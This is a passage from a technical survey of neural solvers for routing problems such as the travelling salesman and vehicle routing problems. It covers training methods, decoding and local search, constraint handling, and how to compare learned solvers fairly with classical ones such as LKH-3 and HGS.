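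*Unsupervised Training for Neural TSP Solver* (Gaile, Draguns and colleagues, 2022) derives another cost formula from a relaxed integer program. Training with it was more stable than reinforcement learning, and the results were about as good on the Euclidean TSP and better on the asymmetric TSP, where the distance depends on the direction of travel. However, someone has to design a suitable formula for each problem, and the formula can restrict the network. For example, *AGDN* (2026), which tests one new network with both kinds of training, had to remove the network's direction-dependent mechanism to use the UTSP loss.

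### Learning from its own best solutions

Self-improvement uses the supervised loss but gets its labels from the network itself. *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes a simple version. In each round, the best network so far samples many solutions to each of a set of random instances. The program keeps the best solution to each instance as its label and trains the network to imitate it. If the newly trained network does better than the previous best, the program switches to it and discards the old labels. Otherwise, the program keeps the labels and adds more in the next round.

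This works only if some samples are better than the network's usual output, so the sampling method matters a lot. Plain sampling often draws the same solution repeatedly, so that paper samples without replacement.

Sampling 256 solutions and learning from only one also seems wasteful. *BOPO* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps 16 of the 256, evenly spaced from best to worst, and pairs the best with each of the other 15. The loss increases the likelihood of the better solution in each pair relative to the worse one, and does so more strongly when the difference in quality is larger. With the same network and number of training instances, this gave smaller optimality gaps on job-shop problems than PPO or self-improvement.

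### Solved examples against reward

Joshi and colleagues (2020) provide the cleanest comparison of the two main methods, supervised and reinforcement learning. They trained identical step-by-step networks, with graph-convolutional layers in the loose sense, on instances of 20 to 50 cities. Each network trained on 12.8 million samples. The supervised networks made ten passes through 1.28 million solved instances, while the reinforcement learning networks used new random instances throughout.

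The reinforcement-trained networks were better with greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring city at each step, both at the training sizes and on larger instances. The supervised networks were better with beam search, which keeps many partial tours in play, and with sampling. An earlier experiment gives a sense of the size of the effect. Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019), in *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, trained identical attention-based networks on 100 cities and measured these optimality gaps at the same size:

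| Training | Greedy | Best of 1,280 samples | Beam search, width 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 10.6% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Reinforcement | 4.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% |

The likely reason is that networks trained with the rollout baseline, which rewards good greedy behaviour, put almost all the probability on one city at each step. That suits greedy decoding, but it makes 1,280 sampled tours nearly identical. Supervised networks spread the probability more widely, which makes their single best guess worse and their samples more varied.

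In another run, with networks about twice as large, the reinforcement-trained networks kept improving on new instances, while the supervised ones stalled after repeated passes over the same 1.28 million labels. This is weaker evidence against supervised training than it looks, because Concorde could have labelled all 12.8 million instances in about two days at the speed given in the 2019 experiment, two minutes for 10,000 instances of 50 cities.

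Newer results show that supervised training can win without beam search. Liao and colleagues compared solvers on 100 cities, with each solver building a greedy tour from every starting city and keeping the shortest. DABL, a supervised solver, had a gap of 0.29%, against 0.46% for POMO. This comparison is less controlled, though, because DABL also augments its training data and the many starting cities provide some of the variety that a search would. SLIM, a self-improvement method, had a gap of 5.51% when applied to POMO's network, although it had been among the best methods for job shops, so the ranking of training methods evidently depends on the problem.

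The methods also combine well. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (2026) trains a diffusion solver first on labels and then by reinforcement learning, scoring each tour after a short run of 2-opt, a local search that swaps pairs of edges. The local search has to stop early because a long run would make all the tours in a group the same, and their lengths would no longer show which one started out better.

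### Choosing a method

The time needed to produce labels rises steeply with the number of cities. In the 2019 experiment, Concorde solved 10,000 instances of 100 cities in three minutes, so a million labels would take about five hours. For 1,000 cities, Min and Gomes list 6.65 hours for 128 instances. At that rate, a million labels would take almost six years, and LKH-3 would need about seven months. Supervised training is therefore an easy choice for small TSPs, but for large ones it requires far fewer labels, a lot of hardware, or a network that can be trained on small instances and then used on large ones.

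Memory limits training from reward or from a cost formula. Ba and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has to store complete solution sequences. With a shared baseline, it stores n tours of n steps, and each step has a score for each of n cities. That is n³ numbers per instance, or a million for 100 cities and a billion for 1,000. UTSP doesn't store sequences, but its heat map still has n² entries.

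If no strong solver exists, as with an unusual scheduling problem, the network has no good solutions to imitate. Reinforcement learning and self-improvement can still be used, because they only need a way to build valid solutions and score them. A cost formula is a good option when the constraints are easy to write as smooth penalties.

Ba and colleagues also point out that a supervised network is unlikely to surpass the solver it imitates. This limit matters when the labels come from a mediocre heuristic, but hardly matters when they are optimal, since no solver can do better and the network is then useful for its speed. Reinforcement learning has no such limit in principle, and self-improvement raises its limit whenever sampling finds a better solution, but both can stop improving well short of the optimum.

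## Turning the network's output into a valid solution

A heat map scores every edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not form a tour. For example, the cities A(0, 0), B(0, 1) and C(1, 0.5) form one cluster, and D(4, 0.5), E(5, 0) and F(5, 1) form another. Suppose a network has learned that tours mostly use short edges, so it scores those highest. Keeping each city's two best edges then gives two separate triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F. Every city has two edges, as a tour requires, but no edge connects the triangles.

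Better scores would not remove the problem. The tour A–B–C–D–F–E–A and its mirror image, B–A–C–D–E–F–B, tie for the shortest, with a length of about 12.24. They share only the edges A–B, C–D and E–F. In a heat map that blends the two tours, those three edges score about 1 and six others about 0.5, so a cut-off keeps either three edges or nine, but a tour needs six. A solver therefore needs a decoding procedure to turn the scores into a valid tour.

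### Building a tour from scores

The simplest procedure is greedy choice with masking. The solver starts at some city, follows the highest-scoring edge to an unvisited city, repeats this until it has visited every city, and returns to the start. Masking means ruling out choices that would break a constraint, here the cities already on the tour. If shorter edges score higher, the tour from A goes to B, C and then D, where the edges to E and F tie. Going to E first gives a tour of length 12.34, and going to F first gives the optimal 12.24. Greedy choice doesn't account for the edge back to A until every city has been visited, so it provides no basis for choosing between E and F.

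Each of the n steps compares at most n scores, or about 5,000 comparisons in total for 100 cities. This is far less work than running the network. A variant goes through the edges from highest score to lowest and adds each one unless it would give a city a third edge or close a loop that leaves out some cities. Sorting the edges takes most of its time.

Sampling picks each city at random, with the probability that the network gives it, instead of always taking the most probable one. The solver builds many tours this way and keeps the shortest. In the example, two samples that differ only at D have lengths of 12.34 and 12.24, so the tie no longer matters. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, although a graphics processor can build many at once. Joshi and colleagues (2019) report that an attention-based solver by Kool and colleagues took six seconds on 10,000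 instances of 100 cities with greedy choice, and an hour with 1,280 samples per instance.

At each step, beam search extends the b most probable partial tours by their most probable edges, multiplies the probabilities along each tour, and keeps the best b. Suppose one edge has a probability of 0.6 but leads only to edges with 0.1, while another has 0.4 and leads to an edge with 0.9. Greedy choice takes the first edge and gets a path with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A beam of width two keeps both edges and finds the path with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

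Beam search with width b takes roughly b times as much work as greedy choice, but again much of it can run in parallel. With the 2019 network, greedy decoding took 6 minutes on the 10,000 instances and gave an optimality gap of 8.4%, while a beam of width 1,280 took 10 minutes and reduced the gap to 2.1%. Choosing the shortest of the 1,280 finished tours instead of the most probable one reduced the gap to 1.4% but raised the time to 40 minutes.

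### Improving a finished tour

2-opt is a local search that removes two edges from a tour and reconnects the two pieces in the only other way that gives a single tour. It keeps the change if the tour gets shorter, and stops when no swap shortens the tour. In the 12.34 tour, A–B–C–D–E–F–A, replacing D–E and F–A with D–F and E–A gives the optimum. Replacing C–D and F–A with C–F and D–A also shortens the tour, to 12.30, but none of the nine possible swaps from there shortens it further. A 2-opt search that accepts the first improvement it finds can therefore stop at 12.30 without reaching the optimum.

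A tour of n cities has n(n − 3)/2 possible 2-opt swaps, which is 4,850 for 100 cities and about 50 million for 10,000. Checking a swap means comparing only four distances, but the search has to check swaps again after every improvement. In the 2019 list, adding 2-opt to another attention-based solver's greedy tours raised the time for 10,000 instances of 100 cities from 8 minutes to 3 hours. Three hours is about a second per instance, so slow code is probably the main reason for the increase.

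A more elaborate local search uses the heat map to decide which swaps to try. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the version that UTSP, DIFUSCO and other solvers have used for large TSPs. Its usual name is Monte Carlo tree search, but it is essentially a guided form of k-opt, which exchanges k edges at a time:

1. Multiply each edge's heat-map score by 100 to get its starting weight.
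2. Build a random tour that favours promising edges, and improve it with 2-opt.
3. Remove an edge, which turns the tour into a path. Draw a new neighbour for the city at one end, favouring promising edges again, and remove whichever of that neighbour's old edges turns the result back into a single path. Repeat this for the new end if needed, then join the two ends.
4. If the new tour is shorter, keep it and raise the weights of the edges just added. Return to step 3.

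In the 12.34 tour, for example, the search might remove A–F and draw D as F's new neighbour. It then has to remove D–E, which leaves E at the end of the path. Joining E to A completes the optimal tour.

How promising an edge is depends on its potential:

Zᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ/Ωᵢ + α √(ln(M + 1)/(Qᵢⱼ + 1))

W is the edge's weight and Ωᵢ is the average weight of all edges at city i. Q counts how often the search has chosen this edge, M counts all choices so far, and α is a constant. The first term favours edges with high weights, and the second favours edges that the search has rarely tried. With α = 1 and M = 1,000, the second term is 2.6 for an untried edge and 0.26 for one chosen 99 times. When the search shortens a tour from L to L′, it raises the weight of each added edge by β(e^((L − L′)/L) − 1), which is close to β times the relative reduction in length. The search does not stop on its own, so the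 user sets a time limit. Xia and colleagues doubt that learned heat maps add much to the search.

### One-shot against step-by-step decoding

In one-shot decoding, the network produces a heat map by scoring all edges before the solver starts building a tour. In step-by-step decoding, the network encodes the cities once, and a smaller part of it, the decoder, then runs once for each of the n cities. In the 2020 version by Joshi and colleagues, the decoder combines the average of all the city vectors with the vectors of the tour's first and latest cities. It compares the result with the vector of each unvisited city to get the probabilities for the next step. The scores can therefore change as the tour grows, but the n decoder runs must happen in sequence.

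Their controlled experiment compared the two approaches using networks of about 350,000 weights each. Both types learned from solved instances of 20 to 50 cities, and the tests used 1,280 instances at each size from 10 to 200 cities, with a beam width of 128. The step-by-step networks did better at the training sizes and generalized significantly better to other sizes. They did so even when the encoder processed every city separately, with no message passing, so the advantage came from the decoder. The one-shot networks were much faster. Solvers that run the whole GNN again at every step, such as Dai and colleagues', were the slowest.

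Ba and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference in quality to the fixed heat map, which cannot reflect the cities already on the tour and so becomes a worse guide as the tour grows. In the six-city example, the best edge out of D depends on whether the tour started at A or at B.

The experiment does not show that one-shot decoding is always worse. Its one-shot networks had only four layers. The 2019 network had 30 and, with beam search, produced slightly better tours of 100 cities than Kool and colleagues' network did with sampling, in a sixth of the time. One-shot decoding isn't always faster either. With greedy choice, the 2019 network took 6 minutes on a test set that Kool and colleagues' much smaller step-by-step network finished in 6 seconds.

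### Appending, inserting and rebuilding

All the step-by-step procedures above append each new city to the end of the partial tour. The network then has only one decision to make per step, but an early mistake stays in the tour. Suppose the partial tour is A–C–D–F–E and only B is left. Appending B gives a tour of length 12.34, while inserting it between A and C gives 12.24.

Insertion involves two decisions, which city to add and where to put it. Building a tour of n cities by trying every remaining city in every position takes on the order of n³ steps, so solvers usually learn only one of the decisions. Dai and colleagues' network chooses the city, and a fixed rule puts it where it adds the least distance. In L2C-Insert, a solver from 2025, a nearest-neighbour rule chooses the city and the network chooses the position. Ba and colleagues found few learned solvers that use insertion, although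 they consider it a promising way to correct early mistakes.

Destroy-and-repair starts from a complete solution, removes some of the cities and puts them back one at a time, usually many times over. It can improve some tours that 2-opt cannot. In the 12.30 tour, A–B–C–F–E–D–A, removing D and reinserting it between C and F gives the optimum. The number of cities removed need not grow with the instance, which helps on large problems. A network can learn either the removal step or the repair step. NLNS (2020) combines two handwritten removal rules with a learned repair rule. LEHD (2023) removes a random stretch of the tour and rebuilds it with the same network that built the original tour.

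### When a legal step leads to a dead end

Masking guarantees a valid solution only if every legal step leaves some way to finish. This is true of the TSP, and of the CVRP when there are enough vans, because if an order does not fit, the van returns to the depot and another van delivers it. With a fixed number of vans, a legal step can leave no way to finish. Putting both four-crate orders in the same van is such a step in the earlier example with two vans.

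Time windows cause the same trouble with a single van. *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which customers 1, 2 and 3 accept deliveries between times 1 and 4, 2 and 4, and 2 and 6, respectively. After serving customer 1, the van can reach either of the others in time, so an ordinary mask allows both. But if it goes to customer 3 first, it will reach customer 2 too late. A perfect mask would require checking whether any valid way to finish exists after each possible step, which is itself NP-hard. Draft limits cause similar dead ends for ships, because a port may be too shallow for a heavily loaded ship.

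Bi and colleagues combine two partial remedies. During training, they penalize late arrivals as well as tour length. While building a tour, the solver looks one step ahead and masks any customer whose visit would make another unreachable. In the example, this rules out customer 3. This lookahead checks every remaining customer against every other, and each further step of lookahead multiplies the work by up to n.

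*LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lets the solver undo choices by backtracking. When no legal customer is left, the solver goes back one step, rules out the customer it chose there and tries another. With unlimited backtracking, this always finds a valid tour if one exists, but it could take exponential time. The solver therefore limits backtracking, and once it reaches the limit, it completes the tour regardless of the time windows.

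*UCPO* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the training, so it adds no work when solving. Its loss compares sampled solutions much as BOPO's does, but ranks every valid solution above every invalid one. It ranks invalid solutions against each other by length plus a penalty for violations.

The three papers report results for 100 customers with tight time windows. An instance counts as a failure if none of the solver's attempts is valid.

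| Method | Failures | Time for 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training only | 100% | 21 s |
| Penalty and one-step look-ahead | 16.3% | 48 s |
| Penalty and two-step look-ahead | 12.9% | 35 min |
| One-step look-ahead, then fine-tuning by ranking | 5.0% | as without ranking |
| Ranking from the start, no look-ahead | 0.9% | as without ranking |
| One-step look-ahead and backtracking | 0.0% | 18 s |

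The times come from different hardware, but Li and colleagues also ran the one-step look-ahead solver on their own machine, where it took 28 seconds. Being able to undo a mistake evidently helps more than looking further ahead. Ranking has a limit that the table doesn't show. Fine-tuning the penalty-only network left it failing on every instance, and only training from scratch brought the failure rate down to 0.9%. Tight windows are hard for classical solvers too. LKH-3 failed on 97% of the instances when Bi and colleagues gave it the same 0.9 seconds per instance as their solver, but on only 0.07% when it had 1.4 days for the whole set.

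Masks can also be too strict. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a CVRP with time windows, return loads and limits on route length, where the strict mask rules out more than 60% of the customers. Relaxing the mask and penalizing violations instead took POMO's routes from 7.0% longer than those of the classical solver OR-Tools to 1.6% shorter, and every solution was still valid.

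The CaR method builds a complete solution, which may be invalid, and then repairs it in 5 to 20 learned steps. On instances with 50 customers and tight time windows, 20 steps left almost no failures. This result depended on training construction and repair together, since a repair network trained separately only reduced the failure rate from 2.67% to 2.59%. Repair, like backtracking with a limited budget, doesn't guarantee a valid solution, so a solver still has to check the finished route, which takes one pass through the arrival times.

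## Comparing a learned solver fairly with a classical one

Researchers usually report how well a learned solver works in a table with one row per solver, one column for solution quality and one for time. An early paper on how to judge such tables, *How to Evaluate Machine Learning Approaches for Combinatorial Optimization* (François, Cappart and Rousseau, 2019), quotes these results, which Kool and colleagues reported for 10,000 random TSPs of 100 cities:

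| Solver | Gap | Time for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Concorde | 0% | 3 minutes |
| Attention network, greedy choice | 4.53% | 6 seconds |
| Attention network, sampling | 2.26% | 1 hour |

With greedy choice, the network appears thirty times as fast as Concorde, but its tours are 4.53% longer than optimal. With sampling, it takes twenty times as long as Concorde and its tours are still worse. Neither ratio means much unless we know what hardware each program ran on and how many instances it solved at once.

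### Two kinds of gap

The usual optimality gap is

g = (c − c\*) / c\*

where c is the cost of the solver's solution and c\* is the best known cost. If the best known tour is 100 km long, a tour of 105 km has a gap of 5% and a tour of 400 km has a gap of 300%. The best known cost need not be a proven optimum. In one experiment, Ba and colleagues followed common practice and used LKH-3's tours as the reference, so LKH-3's own gap was automatically 0.000%.

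Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCO*, a benchmark published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, use the primal gap instead:

p = |c − c\*| / max(|c|, |c\*|)

They set p to 100% if the solver finds no valid solution. Routes and schedules have positive costs, so p is normally (c − c\*)/c. This is the same excess as before, divided by the solver's own cost instead of the best known one, and for a valid solution it always stays below 100%. The two gaps convert as follows:

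p = g / (1 + g)

g = p / (1 − p)

Small gaps are nearly the same in both measures, so a usual gap of 5% is a primal gap of 4.8%. Large gaps shrink a lot: a usual gap of 100% is a primal gap of 50%, and 300% becomes 75%. A primal gap of 77% on a single instance is a usual gap of 0.77/0.23, or about 335%, so the solution's objective value is about 4.3 times the best known one.

Because the primal gap formula takes an absolute value, a solver that finds a 95 km tour when the best known one is 100 km gets a primal gap of 5%, as if it had done worse. Its usual gap is −5%. A gap's name doesn't always match its formula. François and colleagues write "optimality gap", but their pseudocode calculates 1 − c\*/c, which is the primal gap.

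The conversion works for single instances but not for averages. For example, a solver with usual gaps of 0% and 300% on two instances has an average gap of 150%. Its primal gaps are 0% and 75%, which average 37.5%, and converting that average back gives 60% instead of 150%.

François and colleagues had a more basic objection, that the gap measures the network and the search together. In their example, a tour with 12 good decisions out of 13 has a gap of 27.3%, although a simple search would fix it. They therefore compared each network with an artificial decision-maker that picks the optimal next city with a set probability and otherwise draws another city at random, favouring near ones. The network's "ratio of optimal decisions" is the probability at which both have the same average gap. For greedy tours of 100 cities, this ratio was 99.2% for Kool and colleagues' network, with a gap of 4.35%,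 and 97.9% for Dai and colleagues' network, with a gap of 10.74%.

François and colleagues concluded that the networks were already good and that further progress would probably come from better search. The ratio shows how much a few mistakes lengthen a tour, since about two are enough for a gap of almost 11%. But it is weaker evidence about the networks, because a network with the same gap might make many more mistakes that each add less length.

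### Failures in an average

A solver may run out of time or memory on some instances, so a comparison needs a rule for scoring failures. Feng and colleagues count each failure as a gap of 100% and a time of 3,600 seconds. The average gap of 77% that they report for LEHD on 19 hard TSP instances includes such failures, so it doesn't mean that LEHD's tours were typically 4.3 times as long as the reference tours.

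DIFUSCO's average gap on the same instances was 69.04%, with a standard deviation of 45.57 percentage points. Thirteen failures and six tours with gaps of about 2% would give these two numbers. If that is what happened, DIFUSCO did well whenever it finished, and no instance had a gap near 69%.

Ba and colleagues do the opposite. They average over only the solved instances and list the number solved in a separate column. This can make an unreliable solver look better than it is. In their TSP results, the diffusion solver Fast T2T has an average gap of 10.46% and the step-by-step solver INViT has one of 10.67%. But Fast T2T solved only 45 of the 228 instances, while INViT solved 220. If each failure counted as a primal gap of 100%, their averages would be about 82% and 13%. The most informative table gives both the average gap on solved instances and the number of failures, preferably comparing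 all solvers on the instances they all solved.

### Time, hardware and training

*Routing Arena* (Thyssens, Falkner and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparing total time on a test set favours neural solvers, because a graphics processor (GPU) works on many instances at once while researchers usually run the classical solver on one instance at a time. A neural solver that takes six seconds for 10,000 instances averages 0.6 milliseconds each, but a dispatcher with a single instance would wait longer than that.

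Classical solvers can also work in parallel. Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers in Combinatorial Optimization*, ran 16 copies of HGS at once, each with 10 seconds per instance. They finished an average of one instance every 0.625 seconds, although each instance still took 10 seconds. The 0.625-second average matters to a company that plans thousands of routes overnight, while the 10-second solving time matters to a driver who is waiting for one route.

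In *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches to Vehicle Routing Problems*, Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo (2021) recommend also timing every solver on a single processor thread, as is customary in operations research. To compare times from different machines, they suggest dividing by the ratio of the processors' PassMark speed ratings. For example, a processor rated 2,277 should need about a quarter of the time of one rated 594. Thyssens and colleagues extended this to GPUs, but had to use separate reference machines for GPU and CPU solvers because they found no good common scale.

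A single-thread test is useful for comparing algorithms, but it excludes the hardware that neural networks are designed for. Someone choosing a solver would learn more from comparing the cost of running each one on the hardware that suits it.

The comparison also depends on when the solvers are stopped. An exact solver may find the best solution early and spend most of its time proving it optimal. Heuristics often keep searching long after their last big improvement. Thyssens and colleagues allowed 2.4 seconds per customer on most of their CVRP instances, and the better solvers, including LKH-3 and HGS, had gaps below 2% after a twentieth of that time. A fair test therefore uses the same time limit for all solvers or plots solution quality against time.

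The primal integral reduces such a plot to one number by averaging the gap over the run, so a solver with a gap of 4% for five seconds and 1% for the next five scores 2.5%. A fair comparison also runs the classical solver at a fast setting if the network has one. When Feng and colleagues limited the number of trials, LKH-3 took only five seconds to reach a gap of about 1.2% on a TSP of 18,512 cities.

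None of these times include training. Afifi calculates how many instances a network must solve before the energy it saves repays the energy used to train it:

N = D / (e₁ − e₂)

Training an attention-based network for CVRPs with 50 customers used 4.62 million joules. The trained network used 6.60 joules per instance, while the heuristic HGS used 40.69 joules in its 10 seconds, so the energy saved by the network matched its training energy after about 135,000 instances.

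However, HGS didn't need 10 seconds to meet the same quality requirement, a gap below 5%. A run of ten iterations met it with 0.184 joules, and the network never breaks even against that run. Small technical choices can also decide the outcome. With 100 customers, the network used more energy than the 10-second HGS until Afifi switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which cut the network's use from 45.5 to 14.1 joules.

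Training a network this small takes 4.62 million joules, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a dollar in most places. Designing the network and searching for good settings, which Afifi leaves out, probably cost far more. If the customers change so much that the network needs retraining, the training energy has to be spent again.

### Training sizes and test instances

Some published results come from one network that solves every size, and others from a separate network for each size. Results can depend heavily on the training size. With greedy choice, François and colleagues measured a gap of 8.6% on 100 cities for Joshi and colleagues' 2019 network when it was trained on 100 cities, and 53% when it was trained on 50. Separate networks are fine for a company whose instances are always about the same size, as long as the results table is labelled to show that each size has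 its own network.

In their own benchmark, Ba and colleagues used a single network per solver for all sizes up to 100,000 nodes. When a solver had several trained versions, they chose the one that performed best on the test instances. This slightly favours the learned solvers, since a user would have to choose before seeing the results.

Test instances are either synthetic or come from public libraries such as TSPLIB. Synthetic instances are easy to produce in any number, but a network trained on instances from the same generator may have learned patterns specific to that generator. Library instances are more varied and have published best known solutions. They also make the comparison harder for the network, because it must solve a kind of instance it has never seen and because people have often tuned classical heuristics to do well across these same collections.

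Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, argue that the usual synthetic instances can also understate how well learned solvers perform. Each instance has new locations, whereas a delivery company keeps returning to many of the same customers. They created fixed sets of 200 to 10,000 locations and drew both training and test instances of 100 nodes from them. The learned solvers came closer to the performance of LKH-3 and HGS than they did with independently drawn locations, and sometimes beat them. The best test set for a company like the one in Montreal is therefore its own recent instances, kept out of training.

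### The strength of the baseline

Accorsi and colleagues complained in 2021 that many machine-learning papers treated Google's OR-Tools as one of the best open-source routing solvers. On a standard set of CVRP instances, with equal time on the same machine, OR-Tools had an average gap of 4.01%, compared with 0.11% for HGS. A learned solver with a gap of 3% would beat OR-Tools but be far behind HGS.

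Exact baselines vary just as much. Accorsi and colleagues note that in several papers a general-purpose solver with a simple formulation of the CVRP could solve instances with only about 20 customers, while VRPSolver, a specialized exact program, consistently solves instances with up to 200.

Ba and colleagues find that the problem persists in subtler forms, including poor settings. Before its main search, LKH-3 calculates penalties for the cities, which help it pick promising neighbours. The length of the first stage of this calculation is set by the initial period, which defaults to half the number of cities. On TSPs of 10,000 to 100,000 cities, reducing it to 1,000 lowered the average gap from 0.08% to 0.05% and the average time to reach the best tour from 14,600 to 10,800 seconds. The improvement doesn't change any ranking in their table, where no learned solver had a gap below 4% on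 these instances. The setting would matter more under a tight time limit, because a long penalty calculation could use up the available time.

The choice of classical solver made a much bigger difference. On six CVRP instances with at least 10,000 customers, the classical heuristic AILS-II had an average gap of 1.58%, compared with 7.40% for SIL, the best learned solver, and 7.86% for HGS. AILS-II's running time was similar, but few machine-learning papers include it, and without it SIL would appear to have beaten the state of the art. Below 1,000 customers, HGS is still the better choice, with a gap of 0.29% against 0.57% for AILS-II, so the right baseline depends on the instance size.

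Papers also reuse baselines from earlier work. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) still relies on the configuration and code that Kool and colleagues used for their 2019 solver to produce its LKH-3 results. Such reuse makes papers easier to compare, but it can keep a poor setting in use for years.

### How FrontierCO compares solvers

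FrontierCO covers eight problems: the TSP, the CVRP, a job-shop problem with a choice of machines for each operation, two facility-location problems and three problems on general graphs. Each problem has an easy set of instances, which the best classical solvers can now handle, and a hard set, which are unsolved or need very long computation. The hard TSP instances have between 10,000 and 10 million cities.

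Feng and colleagues tested 16 learned solvers, including systems in which a language model writes a conventional program. Every solver had one hour per instance on one CPU core, and the neural solvers also had one GPU. The study mainly compared average primal gaps and reported times only for reference. The classical solver had a smaller average gap than every neural solver on all 16 test sets.

This is a demanding test of solution quality, and the neural solvers had an extra GPU, so they weren't short of hardware. Speed doesn't count, though, and an hour-long run suits heuristics that keep improving their solutions. Most of the routing networks were published versions trained on synthetic instances, so a poor result may mean that the training transferred badly to the test instances, not that the method is weak.

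Results also depend on the choice of reference solutions and classical baseline. Feng and colleagues had no published best solutions for the dominating-set problem, so they ran Gurobi for two hours to get reference solutions. Gurobi's gap of 0.00% after one hour on the easy set therefore means only that the second hour brought no noticeable improvement. For the hard CVRPs, which have 3,000 to 30,000 customers, the classical baseline is HGS, so a solver that matches it may still be well behind AILS-II.

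### A checklist for reading a results table

- **Gap:** Which formula and reference does the table use, and how does it count failures?
- **Time:** Is it for one instance or a batch, and on what hardware? Did all solvers have the same limit?
- **Training:** How many instances must the network solve to repay its training, and how soon will it need retraining?
- **Networks:** Did one network solve every size, and did anyone choose it by its test results?
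- **Instances:** Do they come from the training generator, a public library or the user's own records?
- **Baseline:** Is it among the best classical solvers at this size, with sensible settings?
- **Chance:** If a solver makes random choices, is the result an average over several runs? Accorsi and colleagues give 10 or 50 as the usual number.

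## Routing: results on instances like the training ones

A learned solver usually does best when the test instances come from the same random generator as the training instances and have the same number of cities. Most published routing results come from tests like this, and results on other sizes or on library instances are generally worse.

### Fixed-size results from 2019

In 2019, Joshi and colleagues trained a separate network for each problem size, using graph convolutions in the loose sense, and tested each network on 10,000 new instances of its size. The table compares their average optimality gaps with those of Kool and colleagues' attention-based network and of farthest insertion, a handwritten rule that repeatedly takes the city farthest from the partial tour and inserts it where it adds the least distance.

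| Solver | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutions, greedy | 0.60% | 3.10% | 8.38% |
| Attention, greedy | 0.34% | 1.76% | 4.53% |
| Farthest insertion | 2.36% | 5.53% | 7.59% |
| Graph convolutions, shortest of 1,280 beam-search tours | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.39% |
| Attention, shortest of 1,280 samples | 0.08% | 0.52% | 2.26% |

The attention network was better with greedy choice, and the graph network was better with search. Joshi and colleagues credit the depth of their graph network, which has 30 layers to the attention network's three. The training method is at least as likely an explanation. Kool and colleagues trained the attention network with reinforcement learning, which also gave better greedy tours but worse search results in the later comparison of identical networks.

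At 100 cities, farthest insertion produced shorter tours than the graph network, in 7 seconds rather than the network's 6 minutes. This contradicts the paper's claim that learned solvers clearly beat all handwritten rules in the greedy setting.

A gap of 0.01% at 50 cities is practically optimal, but reaching it took 18 minutes on a GPU, while Concorde found optimal tours in 2 minutes on 32 CPU threads. Joshi and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not match standard classical solvers.

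### The state of the art in 2026

Ba and colleagues ran published, pretrained solvers on TSPs with uniformly random cities. The times below are totals for a whole test set, so they are only comparable within a column. The gaps are relative to LKH-3's tours.

| Solver | Network | 100 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | none | 0%, 11 min | 0%, 5.7 min | 0%, 49 min |
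| GenSCO | attention | 0.0003%, 2 min | 0.033%, 6.8 min | not tested |
| Fast T2T | graph convolutions (loose sense) | 0.030%, 37 min | 0.589%, 9 min | not tested |
| SIL | attention | not tested | 0.375%, 3.5 h | 1.824%, 5.2 h |
| DRHG | attention | 0.0003%, 7.1 h | 0.420%, 3.9 h | 1.802%, 1.1 h |

DRHG's network was trained on smaller instances, so its results at 1,000 and 10,000 cities are technically transfer results, but no solver trained at 10,000 cities did better at that size.

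Learned solvers have improved greatly on 100-city instances. GenSCO reached a gap of 0.0003%, or 30 centimetres on a 100 km tour, in less than a fifth of LKH-3's time. It scrambles a tour with 2-opt moves, then repairs it with a network related to diffusion models. At 1,000 cities, its tours were still close to LKH-3's in length, but it was no longer faster. At 10,000 cities, the best learned solvers were slower than LKH-3 and their tours were about 1.8% longer.

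The survey has no result for graph convolutions at 10,000 cities. In 2023, Sun and Yang reported a gap of 2.58% at that size for DIFUSCO with the guided k-opt search known as Monte Carlo tree search, compared with 3.19% for the best earlier learned solver in their comparison. Their test set may differ from the survey's, so the 2.58% is only roughly comparable with the 1.8% of the attention-based solvers.

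Some learned solvers give up some tour quality for speed. Choosing greedily and without improving its tours afterward, SIL solved the 1,000-city test set in 29 seconds with a gap of 1.95%, about twelve times as fast as LKH-3's full run. But LKH-3 can also stop early, and the survey doesn't report how good its tours were after 29 seconds.

LKH-3's time depends heavily on how people run it. *Fast T2T* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the solver of that name, also includes a test at 1,000 cities. Fast T2T had a gap of 0.58% in 8.6 minutes there, nearly the same as in the survey, so the two test sets were probably similar. However, LKH-3 took 2.57 hours in that paper and 5.7 minutes in the survey, so Fast T2T looks 18 times as fast as LKH-3 in the paper but slower in the survey. Different settings, or a different number of copies running at once, could explain this.

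Li and colleagues also plot the gap against time and find that Fast T2T is ahead of LKH-3 early in the run, at both 100 and 1,000 cities. This is the right comparison for a dispatcher who needs a route quickly, but it has the same weakness, because a faster LKH-3 setup could move the point where the curves cross.

### How Fast T2T works

Fast T2T is a diffusion solver whose network has the same kind of edge gates as the 2019 network of Joshi and colleagues. Unlike DIFUSCO, which needs many steps, it learns to predict the optimal tour in one step from any level of corruption.

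In training, the program corrupts the optimal tour x\* twice, independently and at two different noise levels. The network f predicts the original from each corrupted version, and the loss adds up the two errors:

d(f(xₛ), x\*) + d(f(xₜ), x\*)

Here xₛ and xₜ are the corrupted versions, and d is the cross-entropy. Because both predictions have the same target, training also pushes them towards each other, so the network learns to give the same answer however noisy its input is. This is a variant of the consistency models that researchers developed to generate images in fewer steps.

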